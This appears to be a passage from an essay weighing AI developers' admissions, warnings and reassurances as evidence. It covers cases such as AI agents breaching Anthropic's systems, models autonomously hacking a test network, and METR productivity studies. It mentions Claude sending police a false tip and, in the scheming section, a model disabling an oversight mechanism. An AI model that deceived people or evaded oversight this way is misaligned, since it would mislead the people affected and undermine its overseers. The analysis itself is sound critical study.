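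It makes sense to weigh each part of Anthropic's statement separately, as the Supreme Court did with the confession in *Williamson*. The admission that someone got in is very credible. Cathedral sells security services and gains from publicity, so a cautious reader might at first have thought its story only 70% likely. Suppose Anthropic would confirm a real intrusion with probability 0.8 and an imaginary one with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is then 80, and the reader's confidence rises above 99%.

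Anthropic deserves little credit for candor because the admission was compelled. No law required it, but Cathedral presumably had evidence that it could have shown to journalists. The admission is convincing because two parties with opposing interests agreed.

The claim that Cathedral overstated the risk is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic would want to say this whether or not it was true. If the probability of Anthropic saying it were 0.9 if true and 0.7 if false, the ratio would be about 1.3, and a reader who began at 50% would end at 56%. Cathedral's own view of the risk deserves similar caution, since a frightening breach is better advertising than a minor one. "Limited" is also a matter of opinion, and an employee whose salary leaked might disagree.

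Anthropic's denial that the agents reached the model weights is evidence of intermediate strength. It served the company's interests, but it was specific, and Cathedral could have embarrassed Anthropic by proving it wrong. A startup that wanted attention would probably have announced reaching the weights of a leading AI model, which are far more valuable than salary records, so Cathedral's silence supports the denial. Whether Cathedral broke the bounty rules is irrelevant to how much its agents reached.

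Anthropic's confirmation also lends some support to Cathedral's claim about what AI agents can do. Anthropic could see from its own systems that an intrusion had happened, but it was less able to tell how much Cathedral's staff had guided the agents. Readers still depend mostly on Cathedral for that information.

### Admissions under legal penalty

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing, which gives investors financial information under government rules, that it had lost $567 million from its operations in the third quarter after making a profit in the second. Its revenue grew by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 144% from the first to the second. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports these figures, along with about $895 billion in commitments to future spending, mostly on computing.

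Investors who believed all this might well have paid less for the company's shares. But American securities law penalizes false statements about important facts in such filings and omissions that make the rest misleading. Anthropic could not safely leave out the loss, so the disclosure is almost no evidence of how candid the company is when it has a choice.

The loss is still very credible, and so is the good news in the same filing. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Inventing revenue is as illegal as hiding a loss. A company has more reason to invent revenue than to exaggerate its losses, so the loss may deserve slightly more weight, but the difference is much smaller than between a press release and a voluntary admission.

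Liability for false statements makes the figures in the filing more reliable than the explanations. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, which implies that the problem may pass when the contracts end. That might be true, but outsiders would find it hard to prove that some other cause mattered more. The most alarming figure in the filing, a net loss of $23.3 billion, came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such charges often grow when a company becomes more valuable, so much of the net loss may reflect a rise in Anthropic's value rather than a failure of its business.

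Companies can also fill their filings with warnings because they fear lawsuits. A company that fails to mention a risk may be sued if things go wrong, while a warning about something that never happens does it very little harm. Suppose that 95% of developers with a dangerous flaw in their models would warn investors about such flaws, but so would 90% of developers without one. The warning would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06.

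The filing is also only indirect evidence of what Claude can do. Customers would be unlikely to spend $17 billion in three months on models they found useless, but the figure can't show which tasks the models perform well. The loss shows that the models were expensive to provide, which can also be true of very capable models.

### How many admissions hold up

Outsiders have confirmed the central fact in three of these six cases:

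| Admission | Kind | Evidence beyond the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| A rival led GDPval | Voluntary | Public tasks, but OpenAI recruited the graders |
| SWE-bench Verified was unreliable | Voluntary, slightly pre-emptive | Epoch AI also labels it flawed |
| AI had not greatly sped up Google's research | Voluntary, but promised | None beyond Google's own staff and data |
| Claude sent the police a false tip | Voluntary to the police, partly pre-emptive to the public | Police found the tip |
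| Intruders entered Anthropic's systems | Compelled by Cathedral's evidence | Cathedral reported it independently |
| Anthropic made an operating loss | Compelled by law | Legal penalties for false figures |

None of the six admissions has turned out to be false, but only three have been confirmed. Even if those three were a random sample of all admissions, they would not show that developers' admissions are nearly always true. If 63% of admissions were false, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing three true ones.

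The six admissions are also far from a random sample, since all of them attracted attention and they come from only three companies. Journalists and researchers have good reasons to investigate a boast, but few would spend weeks checking whether a company had wrongly admitted to a weak score. A false admission could therefore go unnoticed for longer than a false boast.

Even a complete list of admissions would not be enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, which also requires knowing how often developers stay silent about real faults and how often they report faults that don't exist. Outsiders have no record of either. The Philadelphia police could confirm Claude's tip only because Anthropic had told them to look for it, and a list of admissions leaves out any false tips that developers have failed to notice or decided not to mention.

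## Developers' warnings and reassurances about dangerous models

When a developer calls its own model dangerous, it is unclear whether that is a statement against interest. The apparent fault is usually that the model is very good at something, such as breaking into computers, and customers pay for capable models.

A warning can cost a developer money. If the developer takes its own warning seriously, it has to delay a finished model or sell it to fewer people. Cautious businesses may choose a less dangerous one, and a government may decide that the model should not be sold.

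A warning can also be profitable, because investors may take it as a sign of a powerful product. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies, which hoped to go public soon, were trying to impress Wall Street while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. Warnings can also create demand for security services, which Amazon and Microsoft both sell. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter telling organizations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

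Frightened governments may also write rules that hurt a developer's competitors more than the developer. If mandatory safety tests cost $20 million a year, a startup with $30 million in the bank might have to close, while the expense would be negligible for a company with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

A warning is weak evidence if investors will reward it whether or not it is true, as the models of two audiences predict. How weak it is depends on how much a false warning would have harmed the developer, which has varied greatly between cases.

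### The charge that warnings are marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, is known for criticizing "criti-hype", criticism that ends up promoting the technology it attacks. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI, suggesting that people predict ruin "when they're selling something." A customer who hears that a chatbot might end civilization may well conclude that it is capable enough for ordinary business tasks such as accounting.

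Vinsel's own complaint is largely about critics. NEPC, an education policy center in Colorado, summarizes his 2024 essay in *Start Where the Pain Is*. According to the summary, he faults academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology but study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which are not causing those harms. So a company's dramatic warning, even if sincere, may do some damage by drawing attention away from duller problems.

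Some critics of AI companies think it is a mistake to call developers' warnings marketing. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, write from the political left and object to AI tools that already help to get people's visas revoked. They worry that dismissing talk of AI doom as advertising "falls woefully short" as an explanation.

Another reply is that some warnings came before the company they might promote. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Many academics with no AI product to sell have issued similar warnings. This is good evidence that the general worry is sincere, but weak evidence that a warning about a particular model is accurate. Sincere people can be wrong, and a company can time a sincere warning to suit a launch.

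The marketing objection is a reason to ignore a developer's warning, but it isn't evidence that the model is harmless. If the objection is entirely right, the developer would issue the same warning whether or not the model was dangerous, so a reader who thought the model 20% likely to be dangerous before the warning should keep that estimate.

### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue an opening sentence with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it held back the full model and published a small version. It then released larger versions in stages, ending in November with the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

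The delay did OpenAI very little harm. The company had no commercial product to lose sales on, and the announcement earned it press coverage around the world. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. The warning may have had nothing to do with the investment, but it evidently didn't deter Microsoft. The main drawback was scorn from researchers, who complained that they could neither check the model nor build on it.

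Outsiders could soon judge the warning. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also described a survey by researchers at Cornell University, in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size. The smaller version had been public since August, so by November withholding the larger one gave little protection.

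OpenAI was right that GPT-2 could write convincing text, but the large-scale misuse it feared did not appear that year. It had described such misuse as a possibility, and releasing the model in stages was a reasonable way to find out. Still, the warning deserved no extra weight as a statement against interest, because OpenAI had so little to lose by making it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had far more to lose when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, because it already had a large business selling its models. It claimed that the new model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could repair their own software first, rather than putting it on general sale. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this program, Project Glasswing, as limiting the model to a few major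 technology companies.

Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use nine weeks later, with added safeguards. It presumably gave up a good deal of revenue in the meantime. But a trial by the world's largest software companies is also a good sales demonstration, and a developer short of computing power loses less by rationing an expensive model, since it could not have served everyone anyway.

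Restricting a model also prevents ordinary customers from finding out if it is worse than advertised. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, quotes a skeptic who made this complaint. The skeptic also suspected that Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" and questioned how much people had helped the model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had published an alarmed video about Mythos within days of the announcement. Responding to critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought the model was probably not hype and had crossed a dangerous threshold, but conceded a lack of expertise in cybersecurity.

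The fullest outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), separately considers the two parts of Anthropic's claim, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. An attacker needs to do both. Finding a vulnerability means noticing, for example, a line of code that mishandles computer memory, and exploiting it means working out the exact input that turns the mistake into a crash or a break-in.

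To compare models on exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch found an innocent explanation for some skeptics' earlier claim that the two models were about equally good. Testers had run some of the benchmarks on an early version of Mythos, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5.

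The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than in an average period of 2025. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models for Project Glasswing, and organizations that search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. The startup AISLE also claimed that small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

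The most telling case was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose code many people and several AI tools had already searched for flaws. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools at finding problems. Epoch concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. Mythos's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

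The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported in the technology publication Digit.

A later criticism is that few of the reported flaws have been fixed. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck, a security firm, had counted 217 AI-found flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had been fixed. This is a serious criticism of a program meant to protect people, but it doesn't show that the model was weak, because maintainers may have more reports than they can handle. The figure would count against Anthropic's warning only if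 most of the unfixed reports turned out to be wrong or trivial.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic probably had not expected. Customers did not get them back until 1 July. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was roughly $127 million a day. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, their 19-day absence would have cost the company about $240 million. The government may have had its own reasons, but Anthropic could have foreseen that officials would treat its models as dangerous after it had spent two months describing them that way.

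The withdrawal does not make the April warning more credible. Whether a statement is against interest depends, as in court, on the source's interests when it spoke, and in April Anthropic could reasonably have expected praise for its caution. Its incentives at the time were too mixed to give the warning much extra weight. The claim about exploiting flaws deserves belief mainly because Anthropic's partners and the British institute could test it.

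### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

By September OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had more reason to fear the consequences of a warning. On 1 September it announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful capabilities in that area. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that OpenAI had paused Astra about a month earlier because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols.

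"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Under the 2025 version, a model qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A Critical rating is therefore more specific than the warning about GPT-2 and easier to prove wrong.

OpenAI nevertheless presented Astra as good news. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company introduced it as the world's most intelligent and aligned model and listed cybersecurity among the fields where it led. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* advertised a version for finding exploitable vulnerabilities as "a major leap in security research" and included a form for businesses to apply for access. A rating that restricts sales for a few weeks and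 then helps sell a specialized product may earn a company more than it costs.

The best evidence for the rating came on 1 December from Britain's AI Security Institute. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than the network Mythos had beaten in April. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute saw this as a sign of how quickly AI's hacking ability had advanced since April.

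According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards were switched off. Public users of Astra would face those safeguards, but the rating is about what the model can do, so it was right to test it without them. The missing defenders matter more, because the 2025 definition refers to well-defended real systems.

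In September, the rating deserved slightly more weight than the other claims in Astra's launch, because it was the only claim that put OpenAI at risk of a forced withdrawal like Anthropic's. That has hardly mattered since December, because the institute's results are much better evidence than anything a reader could infer from OpenAI's motives.

### Secret weaknesses in encryption

A warning is harder to judge when the developer withholds the evidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government but did not name the affected algorithms or describe their methods.

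The week before, on 30 November, Anthropic had published a different finding, a theoretical attack on two new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack would need a more powerful quantum computer than any that exists. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused the company of scaring people for a week with vague hints about research that threatened nobody. Anthropic had itself said that the research had no practical consequences for today's security, so Walsh's complaint was really about the hints. But the next day US agencies revealed that AI companies had also told them about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), so it was wrong to dismiss the whole affair as publicity.

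Britain's National Cyber Security Centre soon confirmed the second discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

This corroboration is valuable but not completely independent. The British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say how anyone had checked it. The agency also wants organizations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the agency's deadlines "aren't optional". Even so, both governments employ expert cryptographers, and the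 companies would have been foolish to tell them about a weakness that did not exist.

Readers had to take much less on trust with Anthropic's earlier cryptographic results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new way to attack a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains why outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result only sped up an attack that was too large to run, so experts had to study the reasoning.

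For the December discovery there is no code to run and no reasoning to study. Asked on 3 December why the agencies had spoken out, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, listed three possibilities in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*:

- Someone had found a way for ordinary computers to attack today's encryption, which would be fairly serious if it was efficient.
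- Someone had found a better attack for quantum computers, so that a smaller machine would be enough.
- Someone had improved the correction of errors in quantum computers, which would also reduce the size of machine needed.

Postlethwaite found nothing public that made any of these more likely than the others. Two days later the companies said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", which seems to rule out the third possibility. Their statement leaves open whether the attack needs a quantum computer. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody has disclosed whether the attack breaks any encryption or only weakens the assumptions behind it.

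The companies' claim to have made a discovery is very credible, because they had little to gain by inventing one that government experts would examine. Their assurance that there is no immediate threat is less credible, because both they and the government wanted to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies had plunged during the week and that the companies had consulted the government about what to disclose. The statement also served the companies by defending their research against calls to restrict it, arguing that other countries' laboratories would make the same discoveries.

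Their actions are more informative than the assurance. Both companies brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Such a change takes a lot of engineers' time, so they would have less reason to hurry if they thought the weaknesses trivial, but they would presumably move even faster if they expected attackers to exploit them next week. The timetable suggests a danger measured in months or years, although outsiders can't yet tell whether the companies will keep to it.

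The statement deserves little extra weight for being against interest, because it made the companies' unreleased models sound extraordinary when both companies hoped to sell shares. Two governments accept the discovery, which is enough reason to believe it is real, but it is still unclear how serious it is.

### Claims that a model is not dangerous

Developers more often claim that a new model is not capable enough to be dangerous. This can look like modesty because it plays down the product. But the developer has a financial interest in a low score on tests for dangerous abilities, since a high score may mean delaying the launch, paying for safeguards or refusing some customers.

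The same company may therefore want a model to look very capable on one test and mediocre on another, and it controls the conditions of both. Eliciting an ability means giving a model the tools, instructions and number of attempts it needs to show it. Developers work hard at this for launch posts, as OpenAI did when it reported Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with a powerful harness. They have less reason to do so when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

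In 2025 critics examined safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and argued that most of the reports did not support their reassuring conclusions. Their first complaint was that the companies published impressive results and then declared the model safe without saying what result would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI's model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four tests related to biological weapons, and OpenAI considered the remaining test nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew they could not already do so.

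The cyber results raised the same problem. OpenAI concluded that its models were not dangerous because they solved too few professional-level hacking puzzles, yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never stated what percentage would have been too high. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but it didn't publish a clear threshold either.

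The other complaint was about elicitation. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, had scored Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got only 0.21 from the same model, and 0.24 from its successor. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Meta had also reported weak results on some cyber tests, and when other researchers repeated them with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests had therefore not shown that its model was harmless, though it probably was.

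The number of attempts also matters a great deal. A model that solves a problem in 15% of attempts will solve it at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time. The 73% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, and later raised it to about 0.72 after allowing several attempts.

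The companies have answered some of this in their documents. Anthropic had already cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. It had also explained that a model that can't solve one set of hacking puzzles is unlikely to help an expert attacker, so failure would rule out a serious danger. That reasoning is sound, but it applies only to a model that fails. Claude Opus 4 solved some of the puzzles, so the reasoning can't establish whether it is safe. DeepMind's revised score shows that a developer will sometimes correct an understatement, even when the higher figure is less convenient. In biological testing, a list of the steps a model can perform might help someone with bad intentions. That is a fair reason for developers to keep some details secret, but a weaker reason for not publishing a threshold.

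Poor elicitation weakens a reassurance even if the developer is honest. Suppose that 80% of new models lack a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it in only half of the models that have it. Every model without the ability passes, but so do half of those with it. Passing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that a model lacks the ability from 80% to 89%. A test that detected the ability 95% of the time would raise it to 99%. A careless tester can easily miss a model's ability to break into a network, but is much less likely to observe that ability in a model that lacks it. This is a reason to trust reports of dangerous abilities more than reports of their absence, whatever the developer's interest.

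Developers' reassurances that a model is not dangerous deserve less weight than the word "safety" in a report's title might suggest. These claims are self-serving, even when the developer describes its model as limited.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Safety reports now commonly say that the developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, which falls between a warning and a reassurance. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include stronger security against theft of the model and filters to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the need for these protections for every earlier model, and it also ruled it out for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model launched the same day. It could not clearly do so for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model was capable enough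 to need them.

This was much weaker evidence than a confession that Opus 4 could help to build a weapon, though some readers took it for one. Suppose a developer would say "cannot rule out" for 95% of models that have a dangerous ability, and for 40% of those that don't, because models near the threshold are hard to classify. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4. Someone who had thought the danger 20% likely should raise that to about 37%, which is enough to justify precautions even though the model is probably not dangerous.

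The wording also carries very little risk for Anthropic, because nobody can prove later that the company could have ruled out the danger in May 2025. A reader who wants to be impressed will take it to mean that the model is powerful. If Anthropic had only published this statement, it would have deserved no extra weight as evidence.

However, the filters used for these protections take computing power and sometimes block biologists with legitimate questions. Anthropic's published policy required the protections once it could no longer rule out the danger, so it was partly keeping a promise. But it ran and interpreted the tests itself, and few outsiders could have objected if it had declared Opus 4 safe, as it did Sonnet 4. Doing so would have saved money, which makes the benefit of saying the opposite clearer here than in the other cases. Anthropic's decision therefore deserves some extra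 weight as evidence that its test results were no longer reassuring.

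## Evaluators, safety groups, critics and insiders

People who don't sell AI models can still gain or lose from what others believe about AI. A safety organization attracts more donors and more attention from officials when its findings are alarming. A critic who has spent years predicting that AI will disappoint gains readers when AI falls short. An evaluator relies on developers for early access to their models and may lose it by publishing a harsh report, but a gentle report may damage its reputation for independence.

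METR, which got a higher score from Claude Sonnet 3.6 than Anthropic did, is both an evaluator and a safety organization. Willison (2025) notes that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and that METR has contributed to system cards for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR (2025) calls it a top priority to track whether AI tools are accelerating AI research. That work looks more urgent if AI makes programmers much faster than if it slows them down.

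### When AI slowed programmers down

In July 2025 METR published the less convenient result. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

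| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken about 80. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the true slowdown could have been slight. It is more certain that the programmers misjudged the effect, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated.

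This seemed to conflict with METR's earlier finding that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. In an article about how it presented the result, METR (2025) said its staff had considered emphasizing the programmers' poor estimates instead of the slowdown. They suspected that the slowdown would not hold for other kinds of work or for later models. But they put "AI Slows Down" in the title of the main graph because they had measured a slowdown, and because they might themselves be overestimating AI.

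The result was only partly against METR's interest. People who doubted AI welcomed it, and it made METR look independent. The finding that programmers can't judge their own speed also makes experiments like METR's seem more necessary. Readers don't need to decide which motive was stronger, because random assignment left METR little control over the answer and METR released its data. One participant also listed 19 tasks on domenic.me, with links to the code and a report on each.

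The experiment is weaker evidence about programmers in general. Its participants knew their projects very well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help the same programmers.

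### A follow-up that broke down

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so both included the possibility of no effect.

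METR also told readers not to rely on these figures. Some programmers had refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a programmer has one such task and another that takes 2 hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 22 hours to 4, but an experiment that includes only the second task will show no saving.

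METR admitted that its experiment with more than 800 tasks gave an unreliable answer, which is embarrassing for an organization. But it also concluded that AI was probably saving more time than it had measured, which its staff had expected and which makes its work look urgent. The flaw is well supported because the programmers described it. Their descriptions also make it plausible that the true saving was larger, but nobody knows how much larger.

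METR's staff disagree about how to interpret such evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers had been. Two months later, a METR researcher, Kwa (2026), inferred from Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in code per day that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but some colleagues disagreed. Kwa's estimate deserves less weight than the experiments because it suits a group worried about fast progress and relies on a figure that Anthropic reported about itself.

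### Changing a published date

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates its own development in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the other writers. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is 50% likely to have happened.

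Kokotajlo acknowledged in a post that the group's estimates had moved later than 2027 by publication and were now "a bit longer still". The Irish Examiner quoted the post in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and gave the new forecast for superintelligence as 2034. People who want governments to act quickly would rather not announce a later date, and the headline shows that doing so also invited mockery. But 2027 was approaching and everyone would soon see whether the story was on schedule, so the group may have been trying to admit the delay before its critics could point it out.

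The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. It forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This revision suited the group, so its reasons matter more. One was that METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete were rising faster than expected, which outsiders can check. Another, which outsiders can't check, was that a new Claude model had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the level of ability he thought necessary, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

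In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and estimated that events were running at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Kokotajlo was struck that three forecasting methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be. The group conceded that it might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its views. It has moved its dates in both directions, which suggests that it responds to evidence, but its starting date could still have been too early.

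### Apes and scheming

Some safety researchers have reported that AI models scheme, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the evidence was too weak to show whether models scheme. All 12 authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. A government is more likely to fund such an institute if it thinks AI is dangerous, so the authors had some reason to prefer the conclusion that models do scheme.

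They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without working out how often an ape would produce an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. When he studied videos of Nim's lessons, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published this, funding for the field collapsed.

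Terrace's report is a better example of a statement against interest than the paper by Summerfield and colleagues that retells it. Terrace gave up his own hopes and damaged his field, and his videos and counts supported him. Summerfield and colleagues were mostly criticizing other people's experiments. Their call for control groups and clearer theories also creates more work for a well-staffed institute, and they insist that the risks are serious.

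Readers can judge Summerfield and colleagues' argument on its merits. In one experiment they discuss, the researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then counted it as scheming when it disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. The instruction might explain the behavior. This criticism weakens the evidence for scheming but doesn't show that models never scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues give several reasons why they might.

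### Mathematicians who concede the point

Critics of AI companies sometimes grant that the technology works. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories condemn AI companies for treating famous problems as benchmarks, which they believe harms mathematics because the real purpose of solving problems is understanding. But they also accept that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics."

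This concession could hurt the signatories, whose fame rests on solving such problems, but it also strengthens the declaration's complaint, since nobody would worry about companies flooding mathematics with proofs if their models could not produce any. The concession is credible mainly because the signatories are among the people best able to judge a proof. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, adds that Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, so he was hardly a habitual opponent.

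Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". Nguyen and the medallists disagree about whether AI is good for mathematics, but both assume that it can do important mathematics. As with Anthropic and Cathedral, the claim that both sides accept is more reliable than the claims that only one side makes.

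Five days after the declaration, other mathematicians tried to avoid any question about their motives. Forty-two fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, expressing "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and stating that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) presents the letter as an answer to people who dismiss such warnings as company hype. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry.

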